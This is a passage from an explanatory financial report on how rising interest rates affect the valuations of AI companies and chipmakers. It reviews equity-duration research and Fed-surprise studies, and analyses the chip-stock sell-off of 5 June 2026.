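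So large losses would require something else to change, such as long-term yields. If the ten-year yield rises by a quarter point and interest rates for later years do not change, the present value of profits more than ten years away falls by about 2.3%. Yields could rise this way if investors expect the Fed to keep rates high for many years, or if they want a larger term premium for holding long bonds.

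A higher risk premium could also lower share prices. A half-point increase in the premium lowers them exactly as much as a half-point increase in yields. A Fed fighting inflation could make investors more nervous about a recession, so that they demand more compensation for owning shares. But the premium doesn't have to rise with interest rates. McKinsey's *What effect has quantitative easing had on your share price?*, written about the years of near-zero rates, argues that long-term investors should treat unusual rates as temporary and leave their discount rates alone, and that they might even want a higher risk premium while rates are so low. None of the managers and board members McKinsey's consultants talked to had lowered the return they required from new investments. Investors who didn't lower their discount rates when yields fell that far have less reason to raise them when yields go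 back up.

### When profits grow along with interest rates

The effect on price also depends on why rates rise. If r goes from 8% to 8.5% because investors expect a stronger economy, g may rise too. If g starts at 3%, the share price falls 9% if g stays the same, 5% if g rises to 3.25%, and not at all if g rises to 3.5%.

*Equity Duration and Interest Rates* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2025) offers a theory of when duration predicts how share prices respond to higher interest rates. If rates rise because people expect faster growth and want to borrow against it, the discount rate and expected growth both rise, and the effects roughly cancel out. If rates rise because people feel safer and want fewer government bonds as insurance, the risk premium usually falls, which offsets the higher yield. Only a "pure discounting shock", such as a drop in the world's willingness to save, raises the discount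 rate without changing expected growth or the risk premium. Share prices then fall by the full amount their duration implies.

Between 1990 and 2024, the long-run US interest rate, after inflation, fell by about 2.5 percentage points, from nearly 4% to about 1.5%. Forecasters cut their expectations of long-run growth by about 0.75 points over that period, and each point of expected growth has been associated with about two points of interest. Lower expected growth therefore accounts for most of the decline, and only an estimated 35% of it was pure discounting. Multiplying the whole decline by the duration of the stock market would overstate the boost to share prices almost threefold.

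The 35% is the residual that growth forecasts and a measure of market uncertainty don't explain, so it includes any errors in those measures. But Gormsen and Lazarus calculate this residual without using share prices, and it still explains about 80% of the differences in how valuations changed across the G7 countries, while the total change in interest rates explains almost none. Seven countries is a small sample, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

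Nissim and Penman, two accounting researchers at Columbia University, found that company earnings tend to increase after interest rates rise, but typically by too little to offset the higher return that investors require. HKUST (2022) describes a measure called effective equity duration, which, unlike Macaulay's older measure, accounts for the tendency of expected profit growth to move with the discount rate.

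In *Interest Rates and Value*, a set of slides from 2021, Damodaran thinks share prices are more likely to fall when inflation pushes rates up than when stronger real growth does. With stronger growth, revenues and profit margins improve and the risk premium stays the same or falls, so share prices may well rise. With inflation, revenues still grow in dollar terms, but companies that cannot pass on their costs earn thinner margins. The risk premium may also rise, because high inflation is usually less stable than low inflation.

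In June 2026, both a strong jobs report and expensive oil raised rate expectations. Expensive oil does not increase demand for AI chips, and a strong month of hiring does not necessarily help AI companies much. Advisor Perspectives points out that cyclical companies, whose sales follow the economy, tend to expect higher profits when rates rise, while the profits of long-term growth companies change much less. A strong economy raises both the discount rate and expected growth for a carmaker, but it may raise only the discount rate for a company whose profits depend on whether AI works out. This seems a better reason than duration alone to expect AI shares to do worse than others on a day of good economic news.

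The case is different if AI itself is the reason for higher rates. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, notes that the surge in data centre investment pushes rates up, and chipmakers collect much of that investment as revenue. *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (Axios, 2026) reports that Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argued in May 2026 that the Fed should respond differently to an unexpected productivity boom than to an expected one. An expected boom is more inflationary because people who think they will be richer can start spending before the extra output exists. Investors who believe in such a boom should raise their forecasts for both AI companies' growth and interest rates. They would have reason to worry only if rates rose by more than the profits justified.

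### Krugman's objection

In *Warning*, a blog post from November 2025, Paul Krugman argues that the Fed's interest rate shouldn't matter much to AI stocks. He was responding to people who hoped that rate cuts would save the AI boom, but if he is right, rate rises shouldn't end it either.

An index of seven very large US technology companies had been falling for most of a month when it jumped on a Monday, after remarks by Fed officials made a December rate cut look more likely. Krugman thought the jump made no economic sense. He accepts the present-value calculation and bases his argument on it. A house provides housing for generations, so its value depends heavily on whether interest rates are 1% or 6%. An asset that earns money for only a few years is much less sensitive to rates.

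Krugman counts data centres among the short-lived assets because rapid progress quickly makes digital equipment and software obsolete. He asks how much the data centres now under construction will be worth in five years, and whether they will be worth anything in ten. A realistic answer, he says, implies that the Fed should have "little to no impact" on the value of the big technology companies. He attributes their shares' strong reactions to market psychology, and notes that technology stocks also rallied on rate cuts in 2001 but then kept falling.

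The table above supports him on the equipment. A data centre with a five-year life loses only 1.3% of its value when the discount rate rises permanently by half a point. Storm writes in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking that specialised AI chips and servers could become economically obsolete within two or three years. If they last three years, the loss is 0.9%.

But shareholders own a company, not just its current machines. Damodaran explains that an analyst valuing a business can assume either that it will close and sell its assets or that it will put some of its profits into new assets and carry on. A company that replaces its chips every five years may earn profits for 50 years. Several of the companies in Krugman's index also make a lot of money from advertising or software, and this income won't disappear when their current chips need replacing.

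But staying in business doesn't by itself make a company more valuable. Damodaran shows that a company's value equals the capital invested in it today plus the present value of its future excess returns, the profits beyond what investors require. If competition limits each new generation of chips to the required return, replacing old chips adds nothing to the share price. The company is then worth about as much as its equipment, and Krugman is right about its sensitivity to interest rates.

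How much higher rates reduce an AI company's value therefore depends on how long it can keep competitors away, rather than how long its chips last. If excess profits stay level for 20 years and then stop, a permanent half-point rise in the discount rate lowers their value by 3.6%. If they grow 10% a year over that period, the loss is 5%. These losses are roughly three to four times the loss on a data centre with a five-year life, and about half of what the constant-growth formula gives for a share with 3% growth.

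Investors in June 2026 clearly expected profits to last. Five years of unchanged sales would cover less than a tenth of the expected price of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, even if every dollar were profit. Krugman guesses that AI is in a bubble, and the later profits may never come. But an investor who expects them should still value them less when long-term rates rise. So a strong reaction to interest rates isn't by itself evidence of market psychology, even if investors are wrong about AI.

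There is a better argument than Krugman's for his conclusion that the Fed's short-term rate is the wrong one to watch. If the Fed cuts rates by a quarter point six weeks earlier than investors expected, the value of later profits rises by about 0.03%, however long those profits last. A large jump in share prices on such news is very hard to justify, unless investors took the officials' remarks as a sign of where rates would be for many years or became more willing to take risks.

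In *The Chips Are Down*, Krugman blamed a later sell-off in 2026, in which the SOX fell almost 8% in a day, on doubts about the demand for computing. Some studies had found, for example, that AI helps people produce far more code but that the benefit to the business is much smaller. Companies that had pushed their employees to use AI as much as possible were also telling them to economise, because AI providers had begun charging much more for heavy use. His explanation doesn't mention interest rates and corresponds to a fall in g in the formula.

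### Chipmakers and companies with distant profits

The companies grouped together as "AI stocks" earn their profits at very different times. Chipmakers are making money from the AI buildout now, while OpenAI and Anthropic need large future profits to justify their expected valuations. A permanent rise in the discount rate should therefore hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than chipmakers.

The difference is larger if a company still needs money from its shareholders. Suppose its distant profits are worth $100 billion today, but investors must first put in $20 billion over the next few years, so the company is worth $80 billion. If a half-point rise lowers the value of the profits by 13%, to about $87 billion, but hardly changes the $20 billion, the company's value falls to about $67 billion, a loss of 16%.

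A chipmaker's current profits protect its shares less from higher interest rates when the share price is high relative to those profits. If a chipmaker's profits grow 20% a year for the next five years and all go to shareholders, those five years are worth about seven times its latest annual profit at a discount rate of 8%. If the shares cost 15 times annual profit, the next five years cover nearly half the price. At 35 times, the bottom of Duprey's range for AI growth stocks, they cover only a fifth, and the rest depends on later profits. Chip shares that had nearly doubled in a few months would have become more sensitive to interest rates if expectations of distant profits drove the rise, and less sensitive if investors mainly expected more profit over the next year or two.

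Inflation is probably less of a problem for chipmakers than for most companies. Krugman says chip prices had "gone through the roof", which suggests that chipmakers could pass on higher costs while chips were scarce. They are more exposed to a drop in orders from the hyperscalers, which might permanently buy less because borrowing has become expensive or because AI disappoints them. If this made a chipmaker's profits 20% lower in every future year, its shares should lose 20% even if the discount rate didn't change.

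## How strongly do technology stocks respond to interest rates in the data?

A surprise quarter-point rise in the Fed's policy rate tends to lower US share prices by about 1% on the day, according to *What Explains the Stock Market's Reaction to Federal Reserve Policy?* (Bernanke and Kuttner, 2005), still the usual starting point on the subject. This loss is roughly twice what a present-value calculation gives for a rise lasting two years. Technology shares seem to react about a third more than the market, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

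### Share prices on the days of Fed surprises

Investors who expect a rate rise adjust prices before it happens, so Bernanke and Kuttner had to separate the surprise in each Fed decision from the part that investors expected. They used federal funds futures. The contract for the current month depends on that month's average rate, and a decision late in the month affects only a few of its days. They therefore scaled up the change in the rate the contract implied:

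surprise = D/(D − d) × (change in the implied rate)

Here D is the number of days in the month and d is the day of the decision. If the Fed acts on the 15th of a 30-day month and the implied rate rises by 5 basis points, the surprise is 10 basis points.

They applied this to 131 days between June 1989 and December 2002 on which the Fed changed its rate or the FOMC met. Rate changes as a whole had almost no link with share prices, but a surprise rise of one percentage point went with a one-day fall of 4.7%, or about 1.2% for a quarter point. The expected part of a rise did not lower share prices. In early June 2026, traders had almost fully priced in a rise by December. If they still expected it when it came, the rise itself should hardly move the market.

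The 4.7% figure drops to 2.6% when six unusual days are left out. On one of them, in August 1991, shares jumped because a coup attempt in Russia had failed. But on another, 3 January 2001, the market rose 5.3% after the Fed unexpectedly cut its rate by half a point between meetings. Leaving out a day like that is hard to justify, because it may show how investors react to the Fed when they are already anxious about technology shares.

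The sample also contains about 41 rate cuts and only 14 rises. Bernanke and Kuttner found no clear sign that investors react differently to the two, but with so few rises they could have missed a fairly large difference.

Surprises that only changed the timing of a move investors already expected had no clear effect on share prices. When a surprise shifted the rate expected three months ahead by as much as the current rate, the fall was larger, at 6.2% per percentage point. Investors evidently care more about where rates are going than about the exact month of a rise, which is consistent with the present-value arithmetic.

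Bernanke and Kuttner used monthly returns for individual industries. A surprise rate rise of one percentage point went with a fall of 11.4% for the whole market, 14.7% for high-tech shares and 16.1% for telecommunications. Energy shares fell 4.0% and utilities 5.4%. The monthly figures are larger than the daily ones mainly because a monthly average captures only about half of a typical surprise, so the ratios between industries are more useful than their sizes. High-tech shares fell 1.3 times as much as the market.

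Allowing for the margin of error, the high-tech fall could be anywhere from about 4% to 25%, and Bernanke and Kuttner could not rule out that all ten industries they studied react equally. In those years high-tech shares moved about 1.6% for every 1% move in the market, whatever the cause. On that basis they should have fallen 18% after a surprise one-point rate increase, but they fell less. This suggests that technology shares were volatile in general, not especially sensitive to interest rates.

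PLANSPONSOR's *Fed Moves Move Nasdaq More* describes a Federal Reserve study that found larger effects but nearly the same ratio. In that study, a surprise quarter-point rate rise lowered the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite by 2.5%, the S&P 500 by 1.9% and the Dow Jones index of older, larger companies by 1.5%.

### Do shares fall because of yields or the risk premium?

Bernanke and Kuttner also split the reaction between expected dividends, safe interest rates and the risk premium. They used a statistical model that forecasts share returns and inflation-adjusted interest rates from their past values. They attributed 6.1 points of an 11.6% monthly fall to the risk premium, 4.8 points to dividends and 0.6 points to interest rates.

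If the risk-premium explanation is right, bond yields are a poor guide to the danger for AI shares, because the Fed could hurt them mostly by making investors nervous. Chicago Booth's *The Conventional Wisdom on Rate Cuts May Be Wrong* describes this explanation as the accepted view for almost two decades. But the estimated split between the risk premium and other causes was never very stable. When Bernanke and Kuttner fitted their model only to data from 1989 onwards, the premium's share fell to 3.3 points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

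Nagel and Xu object to an assumption in the model. Share prices usually fall relative to dividends because investors want a higher premium, and the model assumes that this is equally true on Fed announcement days. It may be less true then, because interest rates are most likely to be the cause on those days.

Nagel and Xu's own method uses dividend futures, contracts that fix a price today for the dividends that S&P 500 companies will pay in a given future year. The price reflects the dividends investors expect and the premium they want for the risk. The value of the index is the sum of these prices, each discounted at the safe yield for its year. Nagel and Xu combine futures prices from before a Fed announcement with yields from after it to calculate how far the change in yields alone should have moved the index.

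Between November 2002 and September 2022, a typical surprise rise in interest rates (one standard deviation) lowered the S&P 500 by 0.42%, and the change in yields accounted for 0.28 percentage points of that fall. For a longer period starting in 1995, the researchers had to use an approximate formula instead of dividend futures, and found an actual fall of 0.25% and a fall implied by yields of 0.26%. They conclude that yields explain nearly the whole reaction.

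The longer sample fits that conclusion almost perfectly. The shorter one, which uses the better method, leaves a third of the fall unexplained, and its margin of error is so wide that the risk premium could account for anywhere from none to most of the fall. Nagel and Xu have shown that the premium isn't needed to explain the average reaction, but they haven't shown that it plays no part.

Using surveys of professional forecasters, they estimate that about half of the yield change reflects higher expected short-term rates and half reflects a higher term premium on bonds. When they measure surprises as Bernanke and Kuttner did, the term premium accounts for almost all of the change.

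Two more decades of data hardly change the estimated size of the stock market's reaction. In Nagel and Xu's longer sample, a surprise quarter-point rise in the policy rate lowers the S&P 500 by about 1.3%, and a Fed surprise that raises the one-year Treasury yield by a quarter point lowers it by 1.7%. These falls are larger than the 0.5% for a rise lasting two years, and their yield data suggest this is because bond investors treat a surprise as news about the next several years. After a surprise, the one-year interest rate that bond prices imply for about five years ahead moves three quarters as much as the current one-year rate.

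### Why a plain correlation misleads

A simpler method is to compare share prices with Treasury yields directly, without measuring surprises. *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2025), a later version of their paper on equity duration, does this for three-year periods between 1990 and 2023. US shares rose by about 4% for each one-percentage-point rise in the ten-year yield, although the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

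The correlation between share prices and yields doesn't measure the effect of rates themselves, so it can't show that higher rates are harmless. Economists call this the identification problem. Good economic news raises both yields and expected profits, so shares and yields can rise together, while an oil shock can raise yields and hurt profits. The correlation can therefore be positive or negative, depending on which kind of news was more common in the period.

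*Rate Risk and Rate Insurance* (Wang, 2026) describes the offset as a kind of insurance. Rates tend to fall in bad times, which supports share prices when profits disappoint.

Jobs reports make the effect of rate changes on share prices especially hard to measure. Of the 23 rate cuts between June 1989 and July 1992, ten came on the same day as the monthly employment figures, usually because the figures were bad. On those days share prices barely responded to the surprise in the Fed's decision, because news of the weak economy offset the effect of the lower rate. On other days, leaving out the six unusual ones, a surprise rate rise of one percentage point lowered share prices by about 3.6%.

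Researchers now get around this by looking only at the half hour or so around a Fed announcement. Prices already reflect any jobs report from that morning, and little other news is likely to arrive in 30 minutes. The estimates are about the same size as those based on the whole day. With Nagel and Xu's main measure, a typical surprise lowers the S&P 500 by 0.23% in the half hour and 0.25% over the day. But the surprises account for 17% of the variation in share prices in the half hour and only about 4% over the day, so the short window removes a lot of noise.

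Even in a narrow window around a Fed announcement, share prices may respond to more than the change in rates. If the Fed raises rates unexpectedly, investors may conclude that it knows the economy is stronger than they thought. Gormsen and Lazarus checked for this by estimating the changes in expected growth and discounting that would fit the moves in yields, share prices and expected volatility after each announcement. A surprise that raises the expected one-year rate by one percentage point raises the ten-year yield by 0.45 points on average. About 0.29 points of that is pure discounting, the part that growth and risk do not explain. Expected growth rises by 0.07 points, though the evidence for this is weak. Share price moves in these windows may therefore slightly understate the effect of higher rates alone.

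The surprises in Nagel and Xu's data are also small. One standard deviation of the policy-rate surprise is about 4 basis points, so their figure for a quarter-point surprise is right only if a shock six times the usual size has six times the effect. A large surprise might make investors panic in a way that small ones don't.

The most serious gap for the argument about AI stocks is that much news about interest rates arrives on days when the Fed announces nothing, as on 5 June 2026. Bernanke and Kuttner report one relevant result in a footnote. In their monthly data, share prices tended to be lower when job growth was stronger than forecasters expected, but the link disappeared once they accounted for surprises in the policy rate. Good news about jobs seems to have hurt shares because it led to tighter policy. This supports McGeever's reading of the May jobs report, but Bernanke and Kuttner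 did not print the full regression, and their data end in 2002.

### Do long-duration shares react more?

To test whether distant profits make a share more sensitive to rates, researchers have to estimate when each company will pay its shareholders. In *Implied Equity Duration*, Dechow, Sloan and Soliman (2004) used company accounts to forecast each company's cash flows, then applied Macaulay's formula for bond duration to the forecasts, as Alpha Architect's *Cash Flow Duration and the Term Structure of Equity Returns* (2019) explains. Shares with longer durations were more volatile and moved more with the market.

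Gormsen and Lazarus (2023), in *Duration-Driven Returns*, estimate duration from growth forecasts instead. They use analysts' predictions of long-term earnings growth and, for companies that no analyst covers, estimate growth from other company characteristics. The faster a company's expected growth, the longer its estimated duration.

*Is there an equity duration premium?* (2022) tries to correct a weakness in duration measures that use the share price. If investors apply a low discount rate to a company, perhaps because they think it is safe, its shares will be expensive and it will seem to have a long duration, even if its profits arrive no later than other companies'. The price-earnings shortcut has the same weakness.

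In their 2025 paper, Gormsen and Lazarus sorted US companies into five groups by expected growth and compared each group's returns over three-year periods with changes in interest rates. All five groups had a sensitivity close to zero to ordinary changes in the ten-year yield, and if anything their shares rose slightly with yields. But when rates rose by one percentage point through pure discounting, the shortest-duration (lowest-growth) group lost about 10%, the longest-duration (highest-growth) group about 30%, and the market as a whole 19%.

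Long-duration shares react more, by a factor of about three, but only when rates rise without growth improving or risk falling. The exact figures are uncertain. The 19% estimate for the market has a margin of error from about 4% to 34%, and the same calculation for a panel of developed countries gives 10%. Gormsen and Lazarus think that errors in measuring the pure discounting part push these estimates towards zero, so they treat 19 years as a lower limit for the market's duration. A common estimate based on dividend yields is about 40 years.

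Their sorting doesn't isolate technology companies, and AI companies are unusual because they are both fast-growing and very large. In a footnote, they report that large companies had somewhat longer durations than small ones in the recent years of low interest rates. Before 2013, small companies generally had longer durations. Estimates from older data could therefore be wrong about the durations of today's largest companies, and even about whether they are longer or shorter than those of other companies.

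*Inferring Stock Duration Around FOMC Surprises* (Chen, 2020) estimates effective equity duration from how share prices respond to Fed surprises. It finds that expected cash-flow growth rises with the discount rate, which reduces the loss in share prices when rates rise.

Another test compares expensive growth stocks with "value" stocks, whose prices are low relative to measures such as the company's book value. Growth stocks should have longer durations, so falling rates should help them more. They did far better than value stocks between 2017 and early 2020, and some investors blamed low interest rates. *Value and Interest Rates* (Maloney and Moskowitz, 2021) found only modest links between interest rates and value stocks' relative returns, and these links varied with the test's design. The data cover 1954 to 2019, according to LeCompte's *Interest Rates and the Equity Value Premium*. The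 clearest link was with the gap between long-term and short-term yields, but even that explained only a small part of value stocks' losses from 2017 to 2019.

PGIM, an asset manager, suggests that the link appears in some periods and not others because the difference in duration between cheap (value) and expensive (growth) stocks changes over time. Gormsen and Lazarus add that Maloney and Moskowitz were looking at all rate changes together. Only about one point of the three-point fall in rates since 1990 was pure discounting. Gormsen and Lazarus estimate that pure discounting had cost value stocks about 20% relative to growth stocks by 2020, and about 10% over the whole period to 2023. Multiplying the full three-point fall by a 30-year difference in duration would imply a 90% relative gain for growth stocks, but the actual difference in duration was well below 30 years.

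The two papers differ more in method than in results. In both, falling rates explain a small part of the long success of growth stocks, so there is little reason to think that a moderate rise in rates would undo it.

Expensive shares can also do poorly without any action by the Fed. In *Cash Flow Duration and the Term Structure of Equity Returns*, Weber found that long-duration shares earned 1.10% a month less than short-duration ones, and that the gap was three times larger after periods of high investor optimism. This suggests that investors overprice long-duration shares and the prices later correct. The gap appeared only among shares that are hard to sell short (to bet against), which Weber identified by their low institutional ownership. The largest AI companies are unlikely to be in this group because most big funds own them.

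### The range of estimates

The table shows the main results as the fall in share prices for a quarter-point rise in interest rates. The first four rows are reactions to Fed surprises, and the others come from changes over three years.

| What rises by a quarter point | Shares | Fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rate, as a surprise | US market, 1989–2002 | 1.2% (0.6% without six unusual days) | Bernanke and Kuttner |
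| Policy rate, as a surprise | S&P 500, 1995–2022 | 1.3% | Nagel and Xu |
| Policy rate, as a surprise | Nasdaq Composite | 2.5% | PLANSPONSOR |
| One-year yield, after a Fed surprise | S&P 500, 1995–2022 | 1.7% | Nagel and Xu |
| Long-run rate, through pure discounting | US market, 1990–2023 | 4.8% | Gormsen and Lazarus |
| Long-run rate, through pure discounting | Longest-duration fifth of US shares | about 7.5% | Gormsen and Lazarus |
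| Ten-year yield, for any reason | US market, 1990–2023 | no clear effect | Gormsen and Lazarus |

None of these estimates isolates AI companies, and none of the dated samples goes beyond 2023. Sensitivity to interest rates could be higher today. Golez and Koudijs (2025), in *Equity duration and predictability*, find that the duration of shares has increased since 1945, and the companies that now dominate the market depend more than most on distant profits.

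This evidence is consistent with technology shares falling roughly 1% to 2.5% after a surprise quarter-point rise in the policy rate. The low end is Bernanke and Kuttner's estimate without the six unusual days, multiplied by their ratio of 1.3 for high-tech shares, and the high end is the Nasdaq figure. If long-term rates rise by a quarter point and stay there, with no improvement in growth, the loss could be 5% to 8%. If they rise because the economy is doing better, technology shares may not fall at all.

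## How much of the 5 June fall can interest rates explain?

The rise in Treasury yields on 5 June can directly explain a loss of 0.5% to 3% on AI shares, but chip shares fell 10.3%. Most of the fall needs another explanation, although the news about rates may have set off some of the selling that made it so large.

### The course of the day

The selling started with Broadcom's results on the evening of Wednesday 3 June. Broadcom (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $10.8 billion from AI chips, 143% more than a year earlier, and forecast $16.0 billion for the next quarter. But it declined to raise its AI sales outlook for the year, and *Nasdaq tumbles 4% as blowout jobs report stokes rate-hike fears* (Moon, 2026) reports that some investors worried that spending on data centres had peaked. Broadcom's shares fell 12.6% on Thursday. The Dow Jones index reached a record the same day, so the losses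 were still mostly in technology shares.

On Friday, chip shares were falling before anyone had seen the jobs report, which came out at 8:30 a.m. in New York. South Korea's Kospi index, in which chipmakers weigh heavily, had lost 5.5% overnight. Nvidia was down 1.2% in early trading, and Intel, Micron, AMD and Broadcom were down between 1.2% and 2.5%, according to Miami Herald's *Nasdaq, S&P futures decline as semiconductors slip* (2026). At 8:07, S&P 500 futures were 33 points below fair value and Nasdaq futures 329 points below, as Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) recorded. (Fair value is the futures price that would match the previous day's close, after adjusting for interest and dividends.)

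Bond investors reacted to the jobs report at once. By 9:06 the ten-year yield was up 6 basis points at 4.54%, according to Briefing.com's *Bond Market Update* (2026), and it ended the day there. Share futures moved much less. At 9:17, S&P futures were 48 points below fair value and Nasdaq futures 419 below, according to *Stock Market Update*, but more than three quarters of that Nasdaq loss predated the report.

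Most of the fall came after the stock market opened. The S&P 500 closed down 2.6% at 7,383.74, and the Nasdaq Composite closed down 4.18% at 25,709.43, its largest one-day loss since April 2025. The SOX had its worst day since March 2020 and lost more than $1 trillion in value, as Miami Herald's *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips slide* (2026) reported. Micron fell 13.3%, Intel 11.3% and Nvidia 6.2%.

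The table divides the day into three parts. The yields just before the report come from Troise and Veiga, and the others from Briefing.com.

| Part of the day | S&P 500 | Two-year yield | Ten-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jobs report | −33 points | 4.05% to 4.04% | 4.48% to 4.50% |
| Around the report, until shortly after 9:00 | −15 points | 4.04% to 4.14% | 4.50% to 4.54% |
| The rest of the day | −153 points | 4.14% to 4.16% | 4.54% to 4.54% |

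If share prices adjust to a jobs report as quickly as Nagel and Xu found they adjust to a Fed announcement, this report lowered the S&P 500 by only about 0.2%. That estimate is probably too low, because few people trade before the market opens and large funds may wait. But if investors spent the rest of the day reacting to the news about rates, bonds should have kept falling too. Instead, the thirty-year bond recovered about half of its morning loss, according to the closing *Bond Market Update*.

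### The duration arithmetic

Six basis points is 0.06 of a percentage point, so a share with a duration of 25 should lose 25 × 0.06 = 1.5%, and one with a duration of 50 should lose 3%.

Dividing a fall by 0.06 gives the duration that would be needed to explain all of it.

| Index | Fall on 5 June | Duration needed |
|---|---|---|
| SOX | 10.3% | about 170 |
| Nasdaq Composite | 4.2% | 70 |
| Russell 2000 (smaller companies) | 3.5% | 58 |
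| S&P 500 | 2.6% | 44 |
| S&P 500 with equal weight for each company | 1.5% | 25 |

A duration of 170 isn't credible for chipmakers. In the constant-growth formula, it means the discount rate exceeds the growth rate by only 0.6 of a percentage point, so at a discount rate of 8%, profits would have to grow 7.4% a year forever. Damodaran's limit on permanent growth allows a duration of only about 29. A single payment would have to be due almost 200 years from now to lose 10.3% of its value from the same rise in rates. A duration of 44 for the S&P 500 is more plausible, since a common estimate for the market is about 40.

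This arithmetic assumes that investors raised the discount rate for every future year by exactly as much as the ten-year yield rose, and that they changed neither the risk premium nor their profit forecasts. Using the two-year yield's rise of 11 basis points instead lowers the duration the SOX would need to 94, which is still far too high. It also treats a rise in two-year borrowing costs as permanent.

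Bond prices on 5 June suggest that investors expected higher rates for several years, and then roughly the rates they had expected before. The thirty-year yield rose only 0.02 percentage points. A profit due in ten years, discounted at a yield 0.06 points higher, loses about 10 × 0.06 = 0.6% of its present value. A profit due in thirty years loses about the same, 30 × 0.02 = 0.6%. The real loss at thirty years was probably smaller, because the bond also pays interest along the way. On this calculation, the rise in yields explains about a twentieth of the fall in chip shares and a little under a quarter of the fall in the S&P 500.

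Research on Fed surprises gives a similar estimate. Nagel and Xu estimate that shares fall 1.7% for each quarter-point rise in the one-year yield after such a surprise. At that rate, a rise of 11 basis points, like that in the two-year yield on 5 June, should lower the S&P 500 by about 0.75%, and technology shares by about 1% if they react a third more strongly. Because this estimate is based on actual share prices, it includes the surprise's usual effects on the risk premium and profit forecasts, which the duration arithmetic leaves out. But a jobs report also brings good news about the economy, which normally makes the fall in shares smaller.

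### Profits, crowding and new shares

A higher discount rate applies to every company, but Troise and Veiga report that S&P 500 companies were close to evenly split between gainers and losers. Makers of everyday goods rose 1.6%, utilities 0.8% and real estate companies 0.7%, according to the closing *Stock Market Update*. Investors usually expect utility and real estate shares to fall when yields rise, because these companies borrow heavily and people buy their shares for steady dividends, which compete with bond interest.

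Their gains count against a rates explanation but don't refute it. Investors who sold technology stocks may have bought them instead, and long-term yields barely moved on 5 June. Bernanke and Kuttner also found utilities only about half as sensitive to Fed surprises as the whole market. Two other price moves fit the rates explanation better. The Russell 2000 fell 3.5% although few of its members are AI companies, and gold, which pays no interest and so becomes less attractive when yields rise, fell 3.1%.

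Lower profit forecasts could explain the fall in chip shares much more easily than interest rates. A share with a duration of 25 would fall 10.3% if investors cut their forecast of long-run annual growth by about 0.4 percentage points, or their forecast of profit in every future year by about 10%. The SOX had nearly doubled in five months, so a fall of that size would have reversed only about a fifth of the gain. Broadcom's shares also lost 7.9% on Friday, but they had fallen further on Thursday, when yields declined.

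But Broadcom's outlook was more than a day old when most of Friday's selling happened. If investors had judged it correctly on Thursday, they had no reason to react to it again on Friday. That makes the timing of the fall hard to explain by profits, and its size is still hard to explain by interest rates.

Ohsung Kwon, chief equity strategist at Wells Fargo, blamed the fall on too many investors already holding the same shares. Kwon called the chip sector "way overbought" but did not think its bull market was over. People can blame crowding for almost any sharp fall, and Kwon offered no measure of it in the Reuters report. Funds Society does provide some independent evidence, reporting that memory and other chip shares made up more than 10% of the shares hedge funds owned in the hope of a rise.

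Funds Society also describes a group of investors who have to sell when prices fall, whatever they think of AI. A leveraged exchange-traded fund promises two or three times the daily return of a share or index. Suppose a double fund has $100 of investors' money and $200 of exposure to chip shares. If the shares fall 10%, the fund loses $20. It now has $80 of investors' money and $180 of exposure, but it may hold only $160, so it must sell $20 by the close. In general,

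forced sale = L × (L − 1) × assets × percentage fall

where L is the multiple. A triple fund of the same size would have to sell $60.

One fund designed to deliver twice Micron's daily return was approaching $8 billion. If it had $8 billion at the start of 5 June, Micron's 13.3% fall would have forced it to cut its exposure by about $2.1 billion that day. Sales like these push prices down further and can force other funds to sell, so they can make a fall larger no matter what started it.

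Some investors may also have been raising cash to buy new shares. SpaceX was due to go public on 12 June, and Carol Schleif, chief market strategist at BMO Private Wealth, thought people were selling to take part. Meta fell 5.5% after a report that it might issue shares to pay for AI infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported the same argument about SpaceX after technology shares fell again on 9 June, but added that investors had already ordered more SpaceX shares than were on offer. Such strong demand means that buyers needed cash, and it hardly suggests that they had lost confidence in AI.

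### The case for rates

Someone who blames the Fed can reasonably object that the ten-year yield is a poor measure of the shock. The two-year yield, a closer guide to Fed policy, closed at its highest since February 2025, and FedWatch's odds of a rate rise by December jumped. A fund manager who expected the Fed to start tightening soon might fear a recession, or just a tougher market, and sell AI shares first because they had risen most.

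Inflation-adjusted yields also look worse for shares. According to Convex's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026), the ten-year real yield rose from 2.07% at the end of May to 2.21% on 8 June, its highest so far that year. A permanent increase of 0.14 points would lower the price of a share with a duration of 25 by 3.5%, and one with a duration of 50 by 7%. If investors ignored the first part of this rise and then reacted to all of it on 5 June, rates could explain much more of the fall than the one-day calculation suggests.

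The ordinary ten-year yield also rose over the week, by 9 basis points. The closing *Stock Market Update* for 5 June reports a fall of 2 basis points, which would count against rates as an explanation for the fall in stocks, but this appears to be an error. Convex's *10Y Treasury Yield in 2026* (2026) puts the yield at 4.45% at the end of May, which is consistent with the rise.

A rise in the risk premium could explain the rest of the fall. For a share with a duration of 25, higher yields explain 1.5 points of the 10.3% fall, which leaves 8.8 points. To account for those, the premium would have to rise by about 0.35 points (8.8 divided by 25). That is not an extreme amount for investors to add to the return they want from chip shares after a shock. But nobody can observe the premium, so a large enough assumed increase can explain any fall.

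If the premium did jump, it probably didn't stay high across the market. In the minutes of its 16–17 June meeting, the Federal Reserve notes that the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect share prices to swing in the near future, was below its historical median. The extra yield on corporate bonds had fallen since the April meeting.

AI shares had also held up through similar news about rates earlier in the spring. On 19 May, during the S&P 500's nine-week run of gains, the ten-year yield reached 4.67%, well above its level on 5 June. The market-implied probability of a rate increase by the end of the year rose from 60% to 85% in the week to 3 June, according to Trading Economics' *Treasury Yields Rise Further After Strong ADP Report*. On the evening of 4 June, the S&P 500 was still slightly up for the week. Between the Fed's April and June meetings, the index gained nearly 6%, largely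 because investors expected higher earnings, even though the ten-year yield rose about 20 basis points.

The thirty-year yield moved above 5% on 5 June, which Moon calls psychologically significant, but it had already closed higher little more than a week earlier.

The jobs report probably prompted some people to sell on Friday who would otherwise have waited, and in that sense McGeever was right to treat it as a trigger, though not the only one. The size of the fall depended more on how far the shares had risen, how many investors held them and how many of those had to sell when prices dropped. If fewer investors had crowded into chip shares, they might have fallen only 1% or 2% after the same report. With so many investors holding them, the shares might also have fallen as far as they did on Friday after other bad news, even if interest rates had not changed.

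### A check for later sell-offs

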